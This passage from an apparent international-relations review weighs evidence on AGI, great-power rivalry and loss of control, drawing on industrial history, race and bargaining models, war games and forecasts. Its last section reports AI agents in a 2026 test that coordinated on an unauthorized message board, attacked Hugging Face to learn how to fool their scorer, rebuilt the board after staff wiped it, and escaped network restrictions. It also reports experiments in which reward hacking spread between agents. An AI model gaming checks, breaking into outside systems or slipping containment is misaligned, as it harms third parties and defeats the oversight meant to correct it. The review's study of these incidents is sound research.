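In the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, Germany made the most famous discoveries in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. American engineers divided chemical production into standard steps that many industries could use. American manufacturers also spread the use of machine tools and interchangeable parts.

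Sharma and Goswami (2025), in *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions*, report from the book that between 1870 and 1913 the American economy grew by a factor of 5.3 and the British economy by a factor of 2.2. But the American population more than doubled in those years, so the difference in output per person was much smaller. They also credit the spread of electricity with giving the United States a lead in output per person by 1900. That is hard to reconcile with Ding and Dafoe's finding that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899. The argument from wide adoption depends mainly on machine tools, which had spread earlier.

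The third revolution, in computing, is the best test because the leading-sector theory's prediction failed. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Japan's productivity grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1983 to 1991, but by only 0.2 percent a year in the 1990s. Ding's explanation is that American companies used computers much more widely.

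There are other explanations. Japan's stock and property prices crashed at the start of the 1990s, which hurt its banks for years. In a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, David Kang argued that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding replied that Japan had reached about 85 percent of American output per person and 71 percent of total output. These two figures can't be based on the same prices, because a country with half the population and 85 percent of the output per person would have only about 43 percent of the total. How close Japan came to overtaking the United States therefore depends on how output is measured.

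Ding also compared a larger group of countries statistically and found that those with broader training in software engineering had adopted computers more widely. This supports the link between skills and adoption, but it can't show that adoption decides which great power comes out ahead, because very few countries have ever competed for that lead.

Even with these weaknesses, Ding's work closely follows the format that reviewers know how to judge, and it includes a case where the rival theory's prediction failed. An author writing about AGI could copy the design without accepting the conclusion.

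If the country that adopts AI most widely gains the most, then a rival that builds AGI first has a smaller advantage, and there is less reason to attack it. This is a problem for the hypothetical manuscript about attacking a rival close to AGI. Its author would have to explain why AGI would be different from every technology in Ding's book.

### Electricity in the British and Russian forces

Ding and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to war. They expected electricity to strengthen armed forces through many small uses, to raise weapons production, and to do both slowly. They also expected the greatest benefits to go to armed forces that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry.

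Their main comparison is between Britain and Russia. Russia was quick to use some electrical inventions, and its forces jammed Japanese radio as early as 1904. But it had no leading electrical companies and imported important parts, which stopped arriving when the First World War began. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from its poorly protected messages, and the Russians suffered a massive defeat. British forces, meanwhile, became very good at reading German signals.

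Russia's general poverty could also explain this. To check, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses and therefore depended less on civilian industry. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign ones. Poverty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the comparison is imperfect because these submarines relied on German engines. Ding and Dafoe admit that a single case can't support a broad generalization.

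The evidence that adoption was slow is stronger, because it comes from several services and countries. The British fleet first carried radio in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to fit radio into its operations, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

Ding and Dafoe calculate that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the advances in deep learning in the early 2010s. They note that adoption may be getting faster in general, and that AI differs from electricity, for example in its autonomy.

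Ding and Dafoe also found that people at the time were bad at predicting what electricity would do in war. Some expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe use these errors to question confident predictions about AI weapons, but they are also a reason to doubt a date in the 2050s.

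### Why AI might spread slowly

An author who applies these findings to AI has to assume that AI is a general-purpose technology and that it will spread slowly, through the skills of many people. In the roundtable, Drezner objected that Ding's theory is of little use for the future unless scholars can recognize a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answered that researchers can look for one in patents, by counting how many technical fields use its vocabulary. This is a reasonable answer on the first assumption, and by late 2026 AI had so many uses that few people would dispute it anyway. But this count does not show how long adoption will take or who will do the work.

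The best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Methods can improve very fast while products and their use change slowly, because organizations have to change how they work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, caution and regulation add further delay. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

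They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In a 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, compares AGI with the internet, radio and automation. These technologies are non-kinetic, meaning they don't destroy things by physical force. To have a military effect, AGI would have to work through hardware or infrastructure, such as fighter jets or pipelines. Connecting software to a fighter jet takes years of engineering and testing, which gives some support to the claim that armed forces would adopt AGI slowly.

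Most of Dumbacher's evidence is about international control, though. Governments have signed binding treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but they have only looser arrangements for cyberattacks and none for automation. Dumbacher expects AGI to follow the same pattern. Autonomous weapons fit it poorly, because the comparison lists them as kinetic but the only control it gives for them is a political declaration. Governments may avoid binding rules on any technology they still hope to gain from, whether or not it is kinetic.

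Near the end of their review, Wei and Solingen raised the most serious challenge to the argument that adoption will be slow. They asked whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers, so that its own "self-replication" could drive its spread. People had to train mechanics for steam engines and redesign factories for electric motors. If AI systems can do the engineering that adoption requires, a country might need fewer engineers and more chips. Ding's reply to the reviewers did not address this question.

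### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use data on the past century to argue that AI that can do research would probably bring a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. To show what this might be like, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times faster. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

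Their argument starts from the human research effort, which grows by about 4 percent a year. Larger training runs and better methods make AI models about ten times more efficient each year at a given level of ability, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. If these trends continued, the amount of research AI can do would grow 25-fold a year. This makes little difference to total research while AI does much less of it than people. Once AI and people do about the same amount, the total would grow nearly as fast as AI research.

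To work out how much technology would result, they use an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is the research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because new ideas get harder to find. When research effort grows by 4 percent a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year.

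To make technology grow ten times faster, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year to make up for the increasing difficulty. Over ten years this comes to:

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.

A century of progress in a decade therefore needs roughly 600 times as much research effort. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, once AI's research effort matches people's, it grows fivefold every year, making it about ten million times larger after ten years. By their equation, that would be enough for more than 300 years of progress. The scenario doesn't depend on AI improving itself faster and faster, though they think there is about an even chance that this will happen.

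One objection is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time. Adding AI researchers wouldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, replace some with simulations, and make so much progress in other fields that the average rate of progress would still be very high.

In a footnote, they try a formula in which additional research effort becomes less useful much more quickly. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow by 19.6 percent a year, while ten times the normal rate in this version would be 15 percent. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

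The case is weaker than the footnote suggests, because growth would reach 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade. If research effort rises steadily, the same formula gives about 70 years of progress in those ten years. The formula also leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. Including this effect, with the same exponent of −2.4, reduces the result to about 35 years.

The two formulas respond almost identically to small changes in today's research effort, but one predicts more than 300 years of progress and the other about 35. This is the model dependence that King and Zeng warned about. Economists estimated the exponent on A from a period when research effort grew by about 4 percent a year, but they assumed the exponent on S. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply both to growth of 400 percent. The argument deserves attention because even 35 years of progress in ten years would be far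 more than most governments are preparing for. But an author should not cite the larger figure as a finding from economic history.

One of their examples, AlphaFold, supports both sides. This Google DeepMind system predicts the shapes of proteins, and they estimate that it produced in one year what would have taken experimental methods 80 years. They also expect its biggest contributions to come later, as researchers work out how to use it, which is what Ding and Dafoe would expect of a general-purpose technology.

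### What had happened by late 2026

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, more than a billion people used AI. Electric motors took twenty years, from 1899 to 1919, to grow from under 5 percent to 55 percent of the power used in American factories. But Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies to the AI figure, since many of those billion people may only ask an occasional question, and giving a company's staff a chatbot is closer to buying one electric motor than to rebuilding the factory.

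The leading AI companies have gone much further. AI writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research. This happened within a few years, so adoption does not always have to wait for a new generation of engineers. But these companies have unusual advantages that a hospital or a navy lacks. They build the technology, employ some of the best engineers in the world, and can usually undo a software mistake quickly.

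We also have some evidence on MacAskill and Moorhouse's predictions. They expected research to speed up most in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics. In 2026 AI solved some of that field's most famous open problems. They also cited the evaluator METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. In early 2025 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour. Three more doublings would bring this to eight hours by the end of 2026. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

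So the premise that AI is getting better at research looks much stronger now than when they wrote. But the mathematical results don't answer the objection about experiments, because proofs don't require laboratory work. They also don't show how quickly the rest of the economy can use what researchers discover. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with AI changing some kinds of research within a few years and most other work more slowly.

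IR scholars could investigate this disagreement now. If Ding is right, countries with more AI engineers should get more out of the same models. If AI is taking over the engineering, that advantage should shrink with each generation of models, and access to chips should matter more. A researcher could compare how long similar companies in different countries take to reorganize around AI, which would give reviewers real cases to examine.

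### Steamboats and systems with their own aims

The industrial revolutions are useful evidence on how technologies spread, which countries gain from them and how institutions respond. Steamboat boilers, for example, often exploded, and the US Congress responded with a safety law in 1838. That law was too weak, and after many more deaths Congress passed a stronger one in 1852. An author could use such cases to argue that governments tend to regulate a new technology only after repeated accidents. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are even partly right about the pace of change, a 14-year delay would be far more dangerous with AI.

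The industrial revolutions provide no evidence about AI systems that pursue their own aims. Steam engines and electric motors had no aims, and people decided where to install them. A theory based on those decisions can help predict whether the United States or China will make better use of AI, as long as people in both countries remain in control of it, but it can't show whether they will remain in control.

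Slow adoption would give people more time to notice problems before they depended on AI everywhere. But a lasting, general loss of control could begin before hospitals and shipyards adopt AI, because it could start inside the companies that build the most capable systems, where adoption has been fastest.

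## Can models, war games and forecasts take the place of historical cases?

Because there is so little historical evidence about a lasting loss of control over AI, some researchers use methods that don't need a past event. They deduce what rivals would do from stated assumptions, put people in an imagined crisis and record their decisions, or ask forecasters for probabilities. IR journals have published studies using each of these methods, though usually to support narrower claims than an author writing about AGI would like to make.

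### A race in which safety costs speed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so more safety lowers performance. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

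If the winning state avoids a disaster, it gets 1 and the losing state gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, both get 0. With η at 0.9, losing is nine-tenths as bad as a disaster.

The better performer doesn't always win, because research involves luck. How much a lead helps depends on the race's decisiveness, m:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance)).

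A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5 percent chance of winning if m is 1, but 99.3 percent if m is 50.

The main result is that openness between rivals about their capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low, but can be more dangerous when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In the first case, cutting corners gains a state little, and a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to cut them. In the second, two states that learn they are almost level will both give up safety to get ahead.

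The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, shows why. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by g. If the laggard loses, its payoff is 1 − η times the leader's safety. It will cut its own safety to that level to win, but no further, because below that level it would do better to lose. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to g/η, unless g is larger than η, in which case it can keep its safety at 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 means a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 means a 90 percent chance.

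This danger comes from the assumption that safety reduces performance. If it didn't, both states would choose complete safety, and even the most intense race would be harmless. An author therefore can't cite the model as evidence that racing makes states cut corners. The assumption is partly true for AI. Testing delays a release, but an AI system that ignores its instructions is a worse product and weapon, so some safety work improves performance.

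The Journal of Conflict Resolution published the model without a dataset. Emery-Xu and colleagues added short historical illustrations, one for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (public or private). In the late 1950s, for example, the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

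These four cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they don't test it, because each was chosen to fit one of the model's four boxes. A reviewer at a journal that expects case studies would ask about other secret programs. The space race is also an odd example of high risk, since a failed satellite launch would not have harmed both countries.

The article has held up better than most writing on AI. Its introduction cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060, and its conclusion treated talk of imminent human-level AI as hype. Both looked outdated within three years, but none of the results depended on them.

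### When two models disagree

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents another model. In each period, a state can use the best version of the technology it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more.

They found that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. As an invented example, suppose a government will use its most powerful AI system only if the chance of disaster is below 20 percent. The chance is now 25 percent, so it uses a weaker system with a 5 percent risk. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 15 percent. The government switches to it, and the risk triples. If the researchers had reduced the risk to 3 percent, the switch would have made everyone safer. In the model, safety improvements are more likely to backfire when enmity is low, because bitter rivals would use the dangerous version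 anyway.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high, a laggard capable enough to have a chance will gamble on a technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance with less risk. In the extreme case of the other model, a close race between states that know each other's capabilities is the most dangerous. Robert Trager is an author of both models, so the difference comes from their assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. States make a single choice in one model and can wait and learn in the other.

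King and Zeng's problem of model dependence therefore also affects theory. An author could defend either conclusion about a close race between the United States and China by choosing a model that supports it. Only evidence about whether governments would wait could settle which conclusion is correct.

### Bargaining with machines

Neither model includes the option of attacking a rival state, so neither supports the invented manuscript's thesis. The bargaining model of war does include that option. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human-level power.

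In this model, two sides divide a pot of resources. War destroys part of the pot, so if the sides agree on the odds and trust each other, some division is always better for both than fighting. If war destroys 20 percent of the pot and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 percent of the original pot from fighting, and both would accept an equal split. But if each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent, and no division can give both that much.

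Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and there would be no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. He also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because both had cities to lose, but an AI side might have no cities, civilians or territory.

His other main cause of war is a shift in power. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left of both pots. People have a 70 percent chance of winning now, so they expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 from fighting at once. For peace, the AI systems can offer at most the whole first pot. In the second round, people can count only on what they would get by fighting then, which is 0.8 times their new chance of winning. They do better by attacking now if that chance will fall below 15 percent,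 even though both sides know all the odds.

If war destroyed 30 percent of the pot instead of 20, people would expect only 0.98 from fighting at once. The first pot alone would be worth more than that, so they would keep the peace however weak they expected to become. Changing the share that war destroys, which nobody can measure, therefore changes the prediction from possible war to certain peace.

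The model also applies only if the AI systems act together, want resources and would suffer losses in a war. Goldstein admits that it doesn't apply to AI far more powerful than people, which would no more bargain with us than we bargain with ants. The model therefore doesn't support claims about superintelligence.

### What a model proves

A formal model proves that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. This can be valuable even if nobody can measure anything in the model, because one counterexample refutes a claim that something must happen. Stafford and colleagues' model provides a counterexample to the claim that safety research must always reduce risk, but it doesn't show how often the research would increase risk.

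A model can also show which unknown quantity matters most. Kreps hoped that openness would make a race to AGI safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, openness is safer than secrecy if m, which sets how much a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning, is below 6, and more dangerous if m is above 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning. In the model, then, Kreps's claim depends on whether a comparable lead in AI would help less than this, which nobody knows.

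Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how confident officials and scientists sound about their progress. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. A researcher could look for the same change in what AI companies and governments say and publish. This would turn part of the model into an anticipation claim with observable implications.

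The American Political Science Review doesn't require formal models to be tested with data, so an author could submit one about AGI. But the author would have to write "under these conditions, a close race is more dangerous" in the abstract, rather than "the AI race is dangerous".

### War games as data

A war game replaces some of the model's assumptions with decisions made by people. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue for using games to study rare events, or subjects on which evidence is hard to get. They define a game as having human players, a scenario, rules, and consequences that follow from the players' actions. They argue that experienced officials who debate each other and face the consequences of their choices behave more like real decision-makers than people filling in a survey.

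The European Journal of International Relations published their article, and other leading journals have published results from war games. In a 2018 article in International Security, Reid Pauly used records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972 to study why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The players, many of them officials and officers, were reluctant to use them even against opponents that had none. The games gave Pauly many separate occasions on which people had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which the historical record couldn't provide.

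A 2023 article in International Organization by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer deals with a subject closer to AGI. They ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that they could break into the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither. Fear about their own system did not push teams to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that were confident in their cyber weapon, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

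This counts a little against the invented manuscript, whose thesis is that frightened states strike first. Its author could test the thesis directly by telling half the teams that a rival is a month from AGI and the other half that the rival is ten years away. The test would need many games, because if five of ten teams attacked in the first group and two of ten in the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six.

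### Games about AGI

Most existing games about AGI have other purposes. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise. In each two-hour session, participants played senior American officials advising the president. They were first told of a huge cyberattack whose source was unknown. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's networks.

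Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, and some of these responses were incompatible. So they most wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also asked for faster analysis of AI systems, backup communications, and a plan written before the crisis. Many thought the government could do very little once the agents had spread that far.

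These findings are useful to a government preparing for such a crisis. They show only how people might respond to a loss of control, because RAND's researchers wrote the agents' escape into the scenario. The exercise also had no comparison group. A later report in the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants on a virus designed with AI. With that many exercises and participants, RAND could start varying one detail at a time, as Schneider and colleagues did.

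Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and AI companies racing to develop advanced AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a session in Paris whose 12 players included former officials and AI researchers. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The teams spent almost nothing on safety research. When the game reached 2027, one team released a system without being sure it was safe, and the system escaped and wiped out humanity.

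The players chose to block the chips and neglect safety, so the session is weak evidence that people in their position might do so. The moderator and the rules produced the extinction and the greater danger to Taiwan, so those outcomes are not evidence of anything. As TIME points out, the designers' belief that powerful AI is near and probably dangerous is built into the game. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, hoped that players would leave with a stronger sense of how fast things could go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for teaching, but a game used for research must also be able to go well.

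The facilitators have also drawn lessons from 43 sessions over four years, including that races are destabilizing and that international agreements are hard to maintain. An outside scholar would want records of each session, because the same people designed the rules, led the play and decided what had happened.

### Would real leaders do the same?

Tecott (2022), reviewing the case for war games in IR in *Article Review 157*, agrees that they suit questions with little real-world data. But she doubts that players, who face no real consequences, behave as leaders would when millions of lives are at stake. She also warns that the staff who decide the outcome of each move can steer a game in the direction they want, and that players may misjudge how an adversary thinks.

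War games have sometimes matched later events. In September 1964, senior American officials and officers played Sigma II, a game about Vietnam. In the game, bombing the North did not stop it from supporting the war in the South, and the United States was drawn in further. The real bombing campaign began the next year, with much the same result. But one success is weak evidence about games in general. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, complained that there was no accepted set of criteria for deciding whether a game was flawed, and that organizational politics too often decided whether people called it a success.

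Sigma II's designers could also have people who had studied North Vietnam play the North Vietnamese side. No one has studied a superintelligence, so whoever plays one in a game about AGI has to invent its behavior. A war game is therefore much better suited to examining the claim that governments would panic than the claim that an AI system would seize power.

Historians may eventually have better records of how governments thought about AGI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a classified process in which officials from several departments worked through how an AI race between the United States and China might develop. If the government releases the records, historians could use them as direct evidence of what officials expected, much as Pauly used the Cold War games.

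### Scenarios

A scenario is a description of a possible future, with or without players. In a 2016 article in International Studies Perspectives, Naazneen Barma and three co-authors recommended scenarios as a source of research questions rather than as predictions. They had used scenarios in workshops where doctoral students discussed imagined worlds several years ahead and then worked out what scholars would need to know about those worlds.

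*AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a similar exercise. In spring 2025, CIGI and the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet held a one-day meeting of people from government, universities and business. A scholar could take a question from such an event, such as who in a government has the authority to shut down a data center, and answer it with existing laws and interviews.

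Readers often find a scenario more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added step makes the whole less likely. If a story about AGI has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. Detail does let readers check which steps happened on time. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for many of its steps. If the early steps come true, its assumptions about AI progress become more credible, but this is much weaker evidence for the takeover in one of its two endings.

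### Forecasts and how they did

The largest structured study of the risk itself is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term political questions) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, part of the reward depended on predicting what other participants would say.

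The table gives median forecasts for AI.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The months of argument barely narrowed the disagreement about extinction. The institute could check the forecast in the last row. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which both groups had thought very unlikely. Both also underestimated progress on several other AI tests, the superforecasters by more. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due by then, on AI and other subjects. Forecasters who did well on these questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so their records don't show whose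 long-term forecasts to trust.

Surveys of AI researchers have larger samples but more trouble with wording. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. When the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent. Extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so either the wording influenced the answers or the groups that answered happened to differ. Goldstein cites this survey for a median of at least 10 percent, which is true of only one wording. The respondents also gave even odds of AI outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of AI being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same achievement.

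### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a suitable reference class nor a reliable theory, so they can rely only on their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that expressing such judgments as numbers makes them look more reliable than they are.

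They also argued that a good forecasting record is weak evidence of skill at judging very unlikely events. The usual score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who says 1 percent overstates the chance a hundredfold, but on average this adds only about 0.0001 to the score. Saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. Someone could therefore exaggerate every small risk and still rank among the best forecasters.

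One reply is that governments can't avoid such judgments. An official who ignores a danger because nobody can measure it in effect treats its probability as close to zero. Evidence also suggests that numbers are more informative than words. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts on world politics in a 2018 ISQ article and found that rounding them into broad categories, such as "likely" and "unlikely", made them less accurate. But most of the forecast questions had answers within a year or so, and many concerned events that resembled earlier ones.

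A better reply is that some decisions don't require a precise number. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI is more than a thousand times higher than Compton's limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Even if their estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still be above that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a judgment without evidence might be wrong by any factor. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defenses against cyberattacks.

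Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 0.38 percent or 3 percent as a measurement. The tournament's results are still good evidence that informed people disagree by a factor of about eight and that both groups underestimated progress in AI, neither of which is a reason to ignore the risk.

In an IR article, an author can use forecasts as evidence that a premise is worth examining or as data on what experts believe. The invented manuscript's author could cite them to explain why a government might fear a rival's AGI within a few years. To show that this fear would lead to war, the author would still need evidence of how governments behave.

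## Do the AI incidents and experiments of 2025 and 2026 supply cases?

The forecasters of 2022 judged the risk from AI with hardly any examples of AI systems slipping out of their developers' control. Anyone making the same forecast at the end of 2026 has several, along with large experiments on how AI agents influence each other. Brief, local losses of control have now happened more than once, but an author still can't give a reviewer a case of a lasting, general loss, because none has happened. The author can only argue from small failures to a large one, and people disagree sharply about how strong that argument is.

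### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent (one copy of a model, working on one task) had to attack a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes what the agents did instead. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explained that the agents had needed only four hours to find a way to work out the code for any task. But they had read a paper about the test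 and worried that the automatic scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents gained nothing by this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the code. The agents had already run their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

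OpenAI took a while to regain control. The first message between agents dates from May 12, during training, and one team noticed such messages later that month. On July 5 security staff began repairs that wiped the message board, but the people in charge didn't know what it was. By July 8 the agents had built another. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on July 20 the company connected it to the intrusion. It stopped the tests and locked away the model that had done most of the damage.

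This is a case of a brief, local loss of control. It is more informative than a case in which an agent keeps running for an afternoon, because people removed the agents' means of coordinating and the agents restored it. One agent started the new board to get help with a task it was stuck on, and the agents don't seem to have been trying to resist anyone.

It is also only one case. A researcher can't treat the 1,200 agents as separate observations, because they read each other's messages and one model accounted for about 95 percent of the activity.

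### The pause in September

On September 20 an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In its safety case (the written argument that the run was safe), OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its network controls had a gap.

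The monitoring worked much better than in July. It raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed, so the safeguards worked only in part.

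OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. It adds that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had announced a separate two-week pause of some training earlier, on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

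The September pause is a case in which a company gave up eleven days in a race because it doubted its own safeguards. It is weak evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because the pause was short and lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down.

For IR scholars, the governments' reactions may be more useful than the pause itself. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that President Trump had agreed with President Xi that week to share information on AI dangers. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. This is direct evidence for an anticipation claim, because a government heard about several real failures of control, cooperated a little with its main rival, and still treated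 speed as a national advantage. One leader's remarks to reporters are limited evidence, but a researcher can add to them with interviews and, eventually, documents.

### Cheating that spreads

The Hugging Face agents encouraged each other, and OpenAI says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted goals from one another. We can't tell from the incident alone how much this mattered, because there was no similar group of agents without a message board to compare them with.

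*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) supplies the missing comparison. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, and Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. Agents received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The honest options were to submit correct code and fail or to report the fault. Agents could also cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

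Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

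Some results are more reassuring. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat.

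These experiments are good evidence that seeing others cheat makes some AI agents cheat more. They are not cases of loss of control, since nobody had any trouble stopping the agents. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on the same model. An author could use the experiments to support one step in an explanation of the Hugging Face break-in.

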